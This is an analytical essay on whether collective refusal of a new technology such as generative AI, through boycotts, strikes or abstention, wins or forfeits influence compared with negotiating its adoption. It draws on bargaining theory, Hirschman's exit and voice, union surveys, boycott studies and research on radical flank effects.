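# Whether organized refusal of a technology cedes or gains influence over how it develops

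## What refusal, negotiation and influence mean here

When a new technology reaches a workplace, a market or a town, the people it affects can refuse it together or accept it on conditions they negotiate. Both approaches have a long history, and people with the same objections to a technology often disagree about which gives them more say over it.

Suppose a games studio buys an image generator. Its illustrators can publicly agree that none of them will use the tool or clean up its output. Or they can offer to work with it on certain terms, such as no layoffs for two years and no training of the model on their own drawings. If they refuse, the studio may drop the plan. It may also hire people who don't mind the tool, and those people will then be present when management writes the rules. If the illustrators bargain, they will be present themselves, but they will have agreed to give the studio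 the cooperation it needed from them.

Artists now face a version of this choice, mostly as individuals. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) describes artists who try to abstain from generative AI to resist it, while they feel more pressure at work and see a tighter, less predictable job market. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse the same tools, argues that non-use can help people regain some agency and take part in collective resistance. Turning private non-use into collective resistance takes organization, though, and most of the definitions depend on that step.

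### Forms of refusal

Organized refusal is a group's joint, declared decision not to use, build, work with, supply or lend its name to a technology. An illustrator who quietly avoids using an image generator is not engaged in organized refusal, and her manager may never notice. The First Amendment Encyclopedia, a reference work on American free-speech law, similarly distinguishes a shopper's private choice of store from a boycott, which is an organized campaign to influence what other people choose.

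A boycott is an organized refusal to buy a product or deal with a firm, usually until the firm meets a demand. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines a strike as a temporary stoppage of work by a group of employees to express a grievance or enforce a demand. Abstention is a body's decision to stay out of, or leave, a consultation, panel or standard-setting process. Negotiated adoption, by contrast, means accepting a technology in return for agreed conditions on its use or a share of its gains.

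The Albert Einstein Institution's *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, a handbook based on the work of the political scientist Gene Sharp, lists 198 methods of nonviolent action, several of which closely fit disputes over technology. Workers can refuse to handle tools that their opponents provide. In a selective strike, they refuse only certain kinds of work, so the illustrators would keep drawing but refuse to use the generator. Citizens can boycott government departments, agencies and other official bodies, which covers most of what abstention means for a charity or a rights group.

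These forms differ mainly in what would end them. The handbook describes strikes as "normally temporary suspensions of labor", and a strike over how an employer brings in a machine normally ends with the machine running under a new agreement. A strike for better terms is therefore a temporary refusal on the way to negotiated adoption. A boycott with a demand works in much the same way. But when a group objects to the technology itself, no concession that leaves it in place will end the group's refusal. Abstention can range from conditional to permanent. For example, one charity might leave a panel until the panel publishes its minutes, while another might leave for good.

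The choice between refusing and negotiating is therefore often less stark than people arguing about it suppose. The Albert Einstein Institution's handbook recommends trying hard to reach a settlement before any direct action, and it treats the ability to fight as a precondition for worthwhile talks. Outsiders also can't always tell where a group stands between refusing and negotiating. A union may say "never" and mean "not on these terms", and a firm that misreads this either way will misjudge what to offer.

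### Exit and voice

The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Unhappy customers or members of an organization can leave, which is exit, or stay and complain, argue, vote or petition, which is voice. Economists already understood exit because markets depend on it. According to *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reassessment from around the book's fiftieth anniversary, one of Hirschman's aims was to convince them that voice could usefully complement exit.

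In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled that he had treated exit as generally free, except where loyalty held people back, and voice as requiring time, effort and sometimes money. He then argued that spending these on voice can become a benefit, as it does for people who value taking part. The assumption of free exit fits shoppers changing brands much better than workers, who lose wages from the first day they walk off a job.

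Exit and voice also depend on each other. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit as a costly step that an organization's leaders can prevent by changing policy, and voice as the members' capacity to take part in setting that policy. Acquiring voice is also costly, but it gives members a share of whatever the organization saves by keeping them. If the organization would lose nothing when they left, there is nothing to share, and their voice is worth little however well they use it.

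*Taking Voice Seriously* argues that leaders respond to unhappy members who can leave easily or cannot leave at all, and respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. One reason, which goes back to Hirschman, is that in this middle case the people who care most tend to leave first, so the group loses its most vocal critics.

*Exit vs. Voice*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, also compares divestment and boycotts with engagement by investors. It concludes that in a competitive world exit does less than voice to make firms behave responsibly. This result applies to most customers, neighbours and employees only where someone has set up a way for them to be heard, because unlike investors they have no vote.

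Organized refusal can combine exit and voice, the two responses Hirschman distinguished. A group that announces its departure and names the conditions for its return is using exit as a fairly forceful form of voice.

### Whether, where and on what terms

People can influence whether anyone uses a technology, where they use it, or under what conditions. A national ban decides whether people use it. A city that keeps a system out of its schools decides where people use it, and the system may still spread in other cities. Conditions include staffing levels, pay, retraining, and who can switch the technology off. Together, the rules about place and conditions make up a technology's deployment terms, which cover where people use it, who uses it, for what purpose, and with what compensation.

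A group often gains one of these kinds of influence without the others. The illustrators might keep the generator out of their own studio while every rival studio adopts it, which gives them full control over where it is used but almost no effect on whether it is used. Or they might win an excellent contract, with a share of the savings, but give up any claim to decide whether the tool comes in at all. Much of the disagreement over whether refusal "works" seems to come from people measuring different things. Someone who wanted the technology gone will count generous severance pay as a defeat, while the official who negotiated it will count it as the best result in years.

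Researchers also choose between these questions. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* objects to the common promise that AI will "augment" workers, because nobody has established that the workers want to be augmented. It advises designers to look harder at non-use instead of building better models for artists, which puts the question of whether to use AI ahead of the terms of its use.

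### What each side gets if talks fail

How much a group can win by bargaining depends heavily on each side's fallback, meaning what that side gets if the two never agree. Leverage is the ability to change the other side's decision, and it depends largely on how poor the other side's fallback is.

The mathematician John Nash gave this idea its standard formal treatment in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which included negotiation between an employer and a labor union among its examples. Nash asked what a reasonable settlement between two equally skilled bargainers must look like. Manea's lecture slides *Cooperative Games* (2016) state the requirements in modern form. No other available deal can be better for both sides, and bargainers in identical positions must get identical results. The outcome must stay the same if either side measures its gains in different units, or if options the two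 would not have picked anyway are removed. The only rule that satisfies all four requirements is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks.

With money the rule becomes simple. Let S be the joint gain from using the technology with the group's cooperation, dE the adopter's fallback and dU the group's. If the group takes x, the adopter keeps S − x, and the rule is to choose x so as to maximize

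(x − dU) × (S − x − dE).

The two brackets always add up to S − dE − dU, whatever x is, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. So each side gets its fallback plus half of what is left over, and the group's share is

dU + (S − dE − dU)/2.

Take S = 100 and dU = 0. If the studio can earn only 20 from the generator without its illustrators, perhaps because the raw output is unusable, then 80 is left over and the illustrators get 40. If the studio can earn 90 by having freelancers use the same tool, only 10 is left over and the illustrators get 5. Their bargaining skill and attachment to their work are the same in both cases. The only difference is how much the studio can earn without them, and each extra point it can earn reduces what the illustrators get by half a point.

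This example illustrates the logic but isn't evidence about any actual dispute. Nash assumed highly rational bargainers who fully know each other's preferences, whereas real unions often don't know what the firm earns. His simple case also assumed that neither side could hurt the other without its consent, which is false when an employer can install a machine over its workers' objections. One way to adjust the formula is to give the group a negative fallback. If going without a deal would leave the illustrators 20 worse off than before the generator existed, and the studio's fallback is 90, their share comes to −5. They would be right to sign, but would still be worse off than if nobody had invented the generator.

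Some illustrators might instead put a value of 30 on having nothing to do with the generator. If the studio's fallback is 90, the two fallbacks add up to 120, more than the 100 available, so no agreement can leave both sides better off. Refusal is then better for the illustrators than any deal the studio would accept, and it makes no sense to call it a failed negotiating tactic.

Bargaining power also comes from being able to wait, as Muthoo explains in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000). The side that can wait more easily gets more than an even split, so unions build up strike funds and firms build up stocks of finished goods. Muthoo gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, who got Britain's Coal Board to stockpile a year's worth of coal before facing the miners' union.

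Muthoo also notes that a rival offer helps a bargainer only if it beats what the bargainer would get anyway. A seller on course to get £60,000 for a house gains nothing from another buyer's bid of £59,000, because everyone knows she won't take it. Similarly, if the studio's 20 is what it could get from another deal, rather than what it earns during the dispute, it can't credibly threaten to switch, because an even split already gives it 50. The illustrators then get 50 instead of 40. If the other deal is worth 90, the illustrators have to match it and are left with 10 instead of 5. Under either version, a group that the adopter can easily do without gets very little.

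### Why the record is hard to read

It is hard to tell from history whether refusal or negotiation gains more influence, because nobody can see what would otherwise have happened. If the studio shelves its image generator a month after the illustrators refuse it, the refusal may be the reason, or the pictures may have been bad. Comparing the studio with similar ones where nobody objected helps a little, provided the studios really are similar and the refusal didn't frighten the other studios' managers.

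Threats of refusal that succeed without being carried out leave the least trace. In Muthoo's account, long strikes come mostly from two sources: bargainers who have publicly tied themselves to demands they can't easily drop, and bargainers who don't know each other's true position. A union whose threat everyone believes may get its terms without a stoppage, and the record will show a smooth negotiation. Official statistics also miss some refusals that do happen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' work stoppage series covers only stoppages that involve at least 1,000 workers and last at least one full shift, so it would omit sixty typesetters who refused a new machine for a month. It also generally leaves out slowdowns and does not try to separate strikes from lockouts.

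The cases people remember are also a poor sample. Most accounts of boycotts mention the United Farm Workers' California grape boycotts of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Fewer mention that the union tried again from 1984 to 1994 and, according to the business encyclopedia Reference for Business, largely failed. Anyone who knew only the earlier campaigns would think boycotts much more effective.

Groups also don't choose refusal at random. The encyclopedia entry *Strikes* describes striking as a last resort, after bargaining and grievance procedures have failed to resolve workers' demands. Groups that refuse are therefore likely to have been in a bad position already, so comparing them directly with groups that settled will make refusal look worse than it is. The bias can also run the other way, since only unions with enough money in their strike funds can afford to stop work. Surveys have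 a similar problem. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* warns that the artists most hostile to generative AI may be the least likely to join a study about using it.

Whether a deal looks successful also depends on when it is judged, because contracts expire and machines improve. If the studio's fallback is 20 when the illustrators first sign and 90 when the agreement comes up for renewal, the amount the formula gives the illustrators falls from 40 to 5, even if no one bargained badly. An observer in the first year will call the deal a success, while one looking after the renewal may call it a surrender. The deal was good for an illustrator who retires before the renewal, but probably not for one who joined the studio the year before the renewal.

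## The case that refusal gives influence away

Most unions that state a position on new technology will accept it on conditions. *The Attitude of Trade Unions Towards Technological Changes* (Peitchinis, 1983) classifies the policies of 54 Canadian unions surveyed in 1979. Twenty-three would accept new equipment if employers consulted them beforehand and tried to limit the harm to workers. Ten had fought earlier changes, decided that nobody could stop them, and turned to bargaining over terms. Nine favoured new technology outright, four were unsure, and eight opposed it. Peitchinis also cites a 1979 American study by Doris McLaughlin, in which about a quarter of unions opposed a new technology at first but usually came to accept it or bargain over its effects.

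Researchers who have read unions' more recent statements report much the same. Hilstob and Massie (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labour*, searched for public material from the 53 unions in the Canadian Labour Congress, found some from 28 of them, and found no union that opposed technological change as such. *An alternative vision for the future of tech and work* covers 19 documents from 17 unions and worker organizations, none of which calls for an outright ban on AI. In April 2026, Liz Shuler, president of the largest US union federation, the AFL-CIO, called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous" (Axios, *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, 2026). Two months later she said a moratorium on data centers, the computing sites that run AI, was the wrong way to get guardrails (Truthout, 2026). State leaders of the federation took the same position in Axios' *Unions prepare for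 battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

These figures measure what unions want, not whether they are right about how to get it. Unions' answers also depend a good deal on who gains. Peitchinis found favourable attitudes in industries that were adding jobs and hostile ones in industries that were losing them. Parker (2022), in *Adapt or Resist*, argues that a union representing many occupations tends to accept automation because the members who keep their jobs benefit, while a union representing a single threatened craft has strong reason to fight it. The split over data centers fits this fairly well. Hsu and Martin (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, report that building trades unions are already benefiting from the construction boom. Several of these unions oppose the moratorium that nurses' and flight attendants' unions support.

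Acceptance can also leave room for refusal. The statements in *An alternative vision for the future of tech and work* claim a right to bargain over whether and when employers introduce a technology, as well as how, and a union with that right could still refuse it.

People who think that refusal costs a group its influence give several reasons, and each depends on something different being true.

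### Others will go ahead anyway

If an adopter can find someone else to build, buy or operate a technology, a group that refuses loses its say without stopping the technology. Britain's National Graphical Association, a printers' union, faced this risk at *The Times* in the late 1970s. According to Peitchinis, it agreed to accept the newspaper's computerized equipment if only its own members operated it, much as the economist George Barnett had advised American craft unions half a century earlier. *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*, by Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues, quotes a trade unionist who gave the same reason in 2023, writing that "if we cannot block the use of AI tools", the union asks to negotiate how employers use them.

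*To the Advocates of AI Shutdown*, an essay by the Decolonial Futures collective, extends the argument beyond the workplace to campaigners who hope that public abstention will halt AI. The collective, several of whose members live or have lived in the Global South, argues that even if campaigners shamed the public out of using AI tomorrow, the systems would keep their momentum, because companies and armed forces drive them and do not depend on everyday users. It also doubts that the people who now control the technology care about the moral authority that earlier critics relied on.

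All of this holds only if whoever refuses can easily be replaced. The essay makes a plausible case that one person's chatbot subscription is easy to do without, but that case does not extend to engineers with rare skills or to a town with the only suitable site for a data center. Groups also form partly to make their members harder to replace. Parker describes a costly campaign in which New York's newspaper typographers, a single-craft union, kept automation out for more than a decade, even though the papers were competing with television at the time.

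Being easy to replace also weakens a group that bargains. Illustrators whose studio can easily manage without them gain little from a deal, and they must weigh that gain against whatever they give up by cooperating, including their public objection to the tool. The members of Decolonial Futures acknowledge that they can't prove their own engagement with AI reduces harm, just as others can't prove that abstention works.

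### Learning what to ask for

People who work under a system every day learn how it harms them. In 2019 the British union GMB negotiated with the delivery company Hermes over the software that managed its drivers. According to Brunnerová and colleagues, Hermes had to change its automated payments so that drivers earned at least the minimum wage and got their bonuses promptly, without having to claim them afterwards. Someone who had never driven for Hermes might well have thought to demand the minimum wage, but probably not prompt payment of bonuses. Some outside evaluators accept AI companies' conditions for access to their models because they similarly hope to learn from the inside.

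Experience with bargaining seems to matter at least as much as experience with the tool. Partnership on AI's *These 3 agreements secured AI protections for 30,000 union workers* covers unions in Ireland, Italy and Pennsylvania that won protections partly by building on existing labor law and older technology agreements. Britain's union federation, the TUC, found that manufacturing unions with many members and long experience of industrial relations already had techniques for dealing with management over new systems, while less experienced unions had to work out policy and guidance as they went. A union that had refused every earlier technology would have no technology agreements to build on.

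Refusal can also hide information from the group that refuses. Decolonial Futures argues that when campaigners shame people for using AI, many keep using it but stop talking about it, so nobody learns how they use it or what goes wrong. This is a good objection to refusal enforced by shaming, but it has less force against a strike that members have voted for, since they know who has agreed to what.

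The knowledge argument's weak point is that using a system may teach people very little about it. The unions in Peitchinis's survey generally knew little about the changes their employers were planning, even though their members would have to work with the results. Software can be harder to understand than a machine on a shop floor, because a driver can't watch an algorithm decide who gets the next delivery. Of the 90 trade unionists who answered this part of the European survey, 60% said they did not yet bargain over a right to advice from an outside data expert but wanted to. Few could hire one themselves, since unions lack the money for algorithm experts (Euronews, 2025).

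People can get some of this knowledge through law without having to accept the technology first. Since 2021, Spain has required companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. Unions helped negotiate that law with employers and the government, so it is hardly an example of refusal, but representatives can now use it to learn about a system they oppose.

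Some union officials go further and think the demand for expertise is itself a way of keeping workers out. The Victorian Trades Hall Council (2024), an Australian union body, told a parliamentary inquiry that constant talk of AI's novelty makes people feel unqualified to discuss it, although workers who have encountered it describe "a new technology causing old problems". A worker who finds that software has put her on a blacklist can object without knowing how the software works.

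### Getting in early

A firm can change its plans cheaply before acting on them. Once it has bought the equipment, retrained its staff and built its schedules around the new process, the same change may cost more than anyone will pay. A group that refuses at the start and comes back later will therefore find most of the important choices already made.

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what researchers now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life people can still control it, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they can see the harms, but "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge called this later condition entrenchment. He also described how forecasts of demand can entrench a technology. Energy planners build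 extra capacity in case demand grows, consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, and the growth makes the forecast look right.

Unions often learn of new technology too late to influence it. One respondent told Peitchinis that management avoids informing employees about a change until it is "an accomplished fact", and Peitchinis concluded that a union can do little once the equipment is running. A worker quoted by the TUC recalled managers introducing new software by saying "this is it". Kung Feng, who co-wrote a report on unions' AI statements, found broad agreement that affected workers should help design technology as well as deploy it, according to Tech Policy Press' *How major labor unions are positioning on AI*.

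Employers seem to agree that timing matters. Australian unions have asked for a right to consultation before an employer decides to adopt a technology. The Minerals Council of Australia, the mining industry's lobby, objects in *Proposals to Use Artificial Intelligence as a Pretext to Expand Union Control* (2025) that this would amount to "effective veto powers". A lobby has an interest in exaggerating, but it would have little reason to object if consultation before the decision gave unions no more influence than consultation after it.

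Collingridge's dilemma is an awkward basis for an argument about early engagement, though, because the people who get in early know the least. If the illustrators join the studio's first trial of an image generator, they can still influence which tool it buys, but they may not realize until a year later that correcting the tool's mistakes has become most of their job. Collingridge recommended keeping several options open and preferring those with low fixed costs, so that people can reverse a mistake at little expense when they discover it. The illustrators could therefore ask for a one-year license and for the studio to keep its old way of working alongside the new one, without predicting any particular harm.

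Being early also gives a group little influence if whoever convenes the talks can ignore it. Genus and Stirling review criticism of the many public consultations that officials hold on new technologies. Critics found that these consultations often stayed marginal while others made the key commitments elsewhere, sometimes even earlier. Collingridge wrote in 1992 that learning by trial and error requires interest groups "sharing power, each having a veto", but consultation panels seldom give their members a veto.

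Refusal can sometimes ease Collingridge's dilemma by lengthening the period in which a technology is still easy to control. Supporters of the data center moratorium, for example, want to pause construction while policymakers assess the effects. But the pause has to cover enough places to matter. If developers can build across the border, the technology becomes entrenched there, and the places that paused will eventually have to deal with it in its finished form.

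### Who is left in the room

Hirschman's point that those who care most tend to leave first also applies when people refuse to take part in decisions about a technology. If the illustrators most worried about a studio's image generator boycott the group writing the rules for it, colleagues who never minded the tool will write them. Decolonial Futures goes further and warns that reckless people often turn what others abandon out of caution into a weapon.

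In Parker's account, leaders of a union with many occupations face this problem when they decide whether to fight automation. If they fight and lose, the members who wanted the fight may lose their jobs, leaving those who opposed it from the start to vote in the next leadership election.

The argument assumes that the people who leave had some effect on decisions while they were there. An engineer who could delay a product by raising concerns gives up influence when she resigns and someone without those concerns takes her place, but an engineer whose managers always overruled her concerns gives up much less.

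The argument also assumes that the concerned people would remain if the group bargained instead, and often they don't. Parker notes that accepting automation also shrinks a union, by removing the members whom automation harms. In the 1950s the AFL-CIO advocated reducing the workforce by attrition, with employers cutting jobs only as people left. Parker counts this as a significant concession because it made recruiting new members very hard. Peitchinis heard of managers who agreed to rely on attrition and then moved displaced workers into unpleasant jobs so that more would quit. Those unions lost the people who had most reason to object, even though they had bargained and won a protection.

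Hirschman's problem arises when unhappy members leave one by one. A group that refuses together can keep its members, its staff and its ability to criticize, even though it loses its votes inside. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how much those votes counted.

### Having something to offer

A firm or a government has little reason to negotiate with a group that will never agree to anything. The AFL-CIO has long tried not to look like such a group. Its first president, George Meany, declared in 1956 that "labor welcomes these technological changes", and he and his colleagues explicitly rejected the machine-breaking tradition. Today the AFL-CIO describes its AI principles as a blueprint for how employers and legislators should introduce the technology. It reports that more than nine in ten respondents in its own polling supported most of the guardrails it proposes. A federation's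 poll about its own program probably overstates support, but the result suggests that the AFL-CIO could offer politicians a popular position.

A group's reputation also matters among the people it hopes to recruit. Decolonial Futures argues that campaigns built on blame harden the views of those who already agree and alienate or silence the uncertain. It accepts that principled refusals have sometimes named harms and disrupted inertia, and asks only that objectors respect people who choose differently.

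But willingness to agree has not reliably brought unions good terms. About 53% of the unions in Peitchinis's survey had won advance notice of new technology, 36% had won retraining and 27% severance pay, but only three unions had won guaranteed employment. Peitchinis blamed managers who refused to discuss the subject and unions that waited for trouble before raising it, so the unions' moderation may not explain these results. In the 2023 European survey, 42% of respondents said their unions were negotiating on AI in some form, and 20% reported an agreement that covered it.

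Some labor activists think cooperation has become the problem. Truthout interviewed critics of the American Federation of Teachers, which is using $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to create an AI training academy. Lois Weiner, an author and teacher union activist, said the labor movement should contest the idea that AI is inevitable, and complained that leaders had made these decisions without informed debate among members. The labor historian Trevor Griffey, an officer of one of the union's locals, said the national union had put too much effort into helping teachers adapt and too little into organizing their power in school districts.

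A group also cannot fully control how the other side sees it. The Australian unions asked for consultation, a fairly moderate demand, and the Minerals Council called it a pretext for expanding union control. And an offer to cooperate is worth something only if the other side thinks the group might refuse. If the illustrators have agreed to every previous tool, the studio will already be counting on their agreement to the next one.

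## The case that refusal creates influence

Supporters of refusal argue that a studio has no reason to offer illustrators anything in return for agreement it already counts on. They describe four ways in which refusing can give a group more influence. The group can withhold something the adopter needs. It can deny a company or a consultation the legitimacy that its participation would have provided. Its firm position can make other people's moderate demands look reasonable. And it can turn individual objections into a norm that a whole profession observes. Some supporters add that a group can be right to refuse even if it gains no influence.

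### Holding back what the adopter needs

A group of AI researchers, journalists and critical scholars compiled *The AI Resist List*, a catalogue of campaigns against the largest AI companies. They argue that AI's current course depends on people's "active participation and tacit consent". They sort the campaigns by which of nine "pillars of support" each one targets, such as funding, data, data centers, labor or adoption by users.

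In the bargaining formula, such campaigns try to worsen a company's fallback. If most freelancers also refuse to use the image generator, the amount the studio could earn without its illustrators falls, so the illustrators get more even though they are no better at bargaining.

Customers are usually easier to replace than skilled workers, so boycotts are a demanding test of this idea. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King 2008) examines why some publicly traded US companies gave in to boycotts that five national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 firms, 53 (about 37%) conceded, according to a summary from Northwestern's Kellogg School, where King is a professor, quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Boycotts that got a lot of media attention were more likely to succeed, especially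 against firms whose reputation had recently declined. Firms whose sales had already been falling were no more likely to concede.

That 37% probably overstates how often boycotts succeed, because the sample could include only boycotts that a national newspaper covered. If three uncovered boycotts failed for every one in King's data, the success rate would be about 9%. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011) gives a more cautious estimate, citing past studies in which a quarter or more of prominent boycotts won some concession.

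Some of these concessions were also fairly easy to make. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem set in his tooth. Toyota dropped the advertisement and announced a 35% increase in its spending with minority-owned businesses. That was a real gain, but Toyota didn't have to change how it made cars. A company has much more to lose by giving up a technology it relies on.

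King's 2011 study measured how 133 boycotts affected the share prices of their 189 targets. For each target, King compared the share price on the day of the announcement and the day after with the price predicted from its past behavior. Share prices fell by half a percent on average when a boycott began, and by a further 0.7% for each day of national coverage, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Demonstrations, celebrity endorsements and the backing of a formal organization all brought more coverage, though none directly affected the share price. Boycotts of firms that ranked high on *Fortune* magazine's list of admired companies got 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked firms. A small, little-known games studio therefore has less to fear from a boycott than a famous one.

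Researchers disagree about how much boycotts reduce sales. In *Do Boycotts Work?* (Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research), King says the typical boycott has little effect on revenue, partly because participants often weren't customers. Animal rights activists who boycott KFC, for example, already bought little chicken. Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, cites a 4.7% fall in sales after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s and a $50 million loss for the clothing company Fruit of the Loom during a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras. Soule was arguing the "yes" side of a debate, so these are presumably among the stronger cases.

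A boycott can even raise sales. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* describes a study by Anna Tuchman and two other marketing researchers of one company caught in a political dispute on social media. The company's supporters bought so much in response that they more than offset the boycott. This seems most likely when a dispute already divides people by party, and less likely when the complaint is about, say, how a firm treats its illustrators.

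Boycotts also compete for attention. The six largest US newspapers mentioned only 213 boycotts between 1990 and 2007, according to Fortune (2017), while a single anti-Trump campaign, #GrabYourWallet, targeted more than 50 companies in about its first 200 days. King suspects that companies now do better to wait for news coverage to move on. Anyone organizing a boycott of a chatbot such as ChatGPT has to hold attention for longer than the company expects.

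### Denying a good name

If boycotts work mainly through reputation, then customers withhold their approval more than their money, and a group can withhold approval without being a customer. When a government convenes a panel on a new technology, it gets the members' advice and can also tell the public whom it consulted. If a rights group stays away and explains why, it is harder for the government to cite the panel as a sign of approval.

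Refusal can also make third parties nervous. Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* describes a study which found that politicians refunded a significantly larger proportion of campaign contributions from companies that activists boycotted. The politicians had not joined the boycott, and many may not have cared about the issue, but they didn't want to be associated with the companies.

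Experts can withhold their names and skills in the same way. Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was on a team that hoped to improve the algorithms that advise courts on pretrial release. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) recounts how community organizers persuaded her that even a better algorithm would make the team complicit in an unjust system. The team instead built a tool to estimate the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty. The tool gave people who study courts a different question to consider, but it did not stop anyone else from building the original kind of algorithm.

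When refusing to join a panel fails, it is usually because the convener invites a milder critic and the public doesn't know the difference, so the panel looks much as it would have. Companies can also repair their reputations without conceding anything. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television shows that it considered hostile to family values. After two months Burger King bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television".

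Outside pressure on a company sometimes creates jobs inside it for people other than those who applied the pressure. King argues in Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* that activists create opportunities for reform as well as exploiting existing ones. A company under pressure may start publishing a social responsibility report, lack the expertise to produce it, and hire specialists and often former activists. The people who refused may get nothing directly, while their former colleagues gain offices, data and some influence over what the company measures.

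### Making moderates look reasonable

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's uncompromising wing changes the prospects of its moderate wing. The radicals can help the moderates by making them look sensible in comparison, or hurt them if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do.

The best-known historical evidence comes from the American civil rights movement. Haines's *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* argues that growing Black radicalism made mainstream organizations more successful. According to Morgan's *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990), Haines tested this using figures for seven organizations' "exogenous income", meaning money from outside sources such as individuals, churches, unions, foundations and corporations. He concluded that radical groups and urban riots had led white donors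 to give more to moderate groups.

Donations are a sensible measure because giving money costs the donor something. But the 1960s also brought marches, court victories and new civil rights laws, any of which could have prompted donations. Causation could also run the other way, since some activists may turn to radical tactics because moderates already get most of the public's attention.

Experiments can avoid that problem. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about one activist group, whose agenda and tactics the researchers varied separately, and then about a second, moderate group, which the researchers described identically to everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the first group's radical tactics were blocking traffic and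 dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails. In the climate experiment, they were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

Radical tactics substantially reduced support for the group that used them, but they raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 on the climate experiment's 100-point scale. Both increases are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, but each came from reading a few paragraphs. Participants who read about radical tactics saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more, and their support for the broader cause didn't fall.

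A radical agenda alone made almost no difference to the moderates. Reading about a group that wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year did not make people warmer towards a moderate climate group unless the first group also did something alarming. This is a problem for people who use the radical flank effect to defend refusing a technology. Illustrators who demand a permanent ban on image generators but only publish a letter about it have a radical agenda and mild tactics, so on these results they would do little for colleagues asking for a one-year license. Most boycotts and abstentions are similarly quiet, while the evidence for the effect comes largely from much more disruptive protest.

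In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil, which wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, spent a week disrupting the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests (*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, 2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in the result. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which makes coincidence less likely. Still, the annual UN climate summit opened within days of the protests and may have contributed to the rise, and nobody in Britain could serve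 as an unexposed comparison group.

Later findings are more mixed. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that tactics such as blocking public transportation lowered support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax. It found no gain for a more moderate group. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, describes two experiments, one about a British university's catering (485 people) and one about fracking in the United States (455 people). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the first experiment but only lowered support for the radicals in the second. Two studies by Nylund and colleagues, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, found that disruptive protest lowered support for the activists but found no evidence that it harmed the wider climate movement,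 according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

The disagreement may arise partly because the effect fades and depends on the audience. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German news outlets. A language model, checked against human raters, classified attitudes toward the moderate group Fridays for Future. The study then tested whether coverage of Last Generation, a group known for blocking roads, changed those attitudes more than coverage of Fridays for Future itself did.

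Over 30 days, more coverage of Last Generation was associated with friendlier articles about moderate climate groups and friendlier comments at left-leaning outlets, but more hostile comments at right-leaning ones. Over longer periods the gains disappeared, and more coverage was associated with slightly less friendly comments at left-leaning outlets. If this holds elsewhere, moderates have perhaps a month to benefit from the attention, and it won't help them much with people who already dislike the cause.

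Radical tactics do sometimes seem to discredit the wider movement. Extinction Rebellion activists once disrupted a train station in a mostly working-class area at rush hour, and ugly videos showed them in conflict with passengers. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), the episode probably hurt the group's goals and maybe the whole British climate movement. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments, on causes from animal rights to opposition to abortion, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. Willer and Feinberg, who also found the benefit to moderates, ran those experiments with Chloe Kovacheff.

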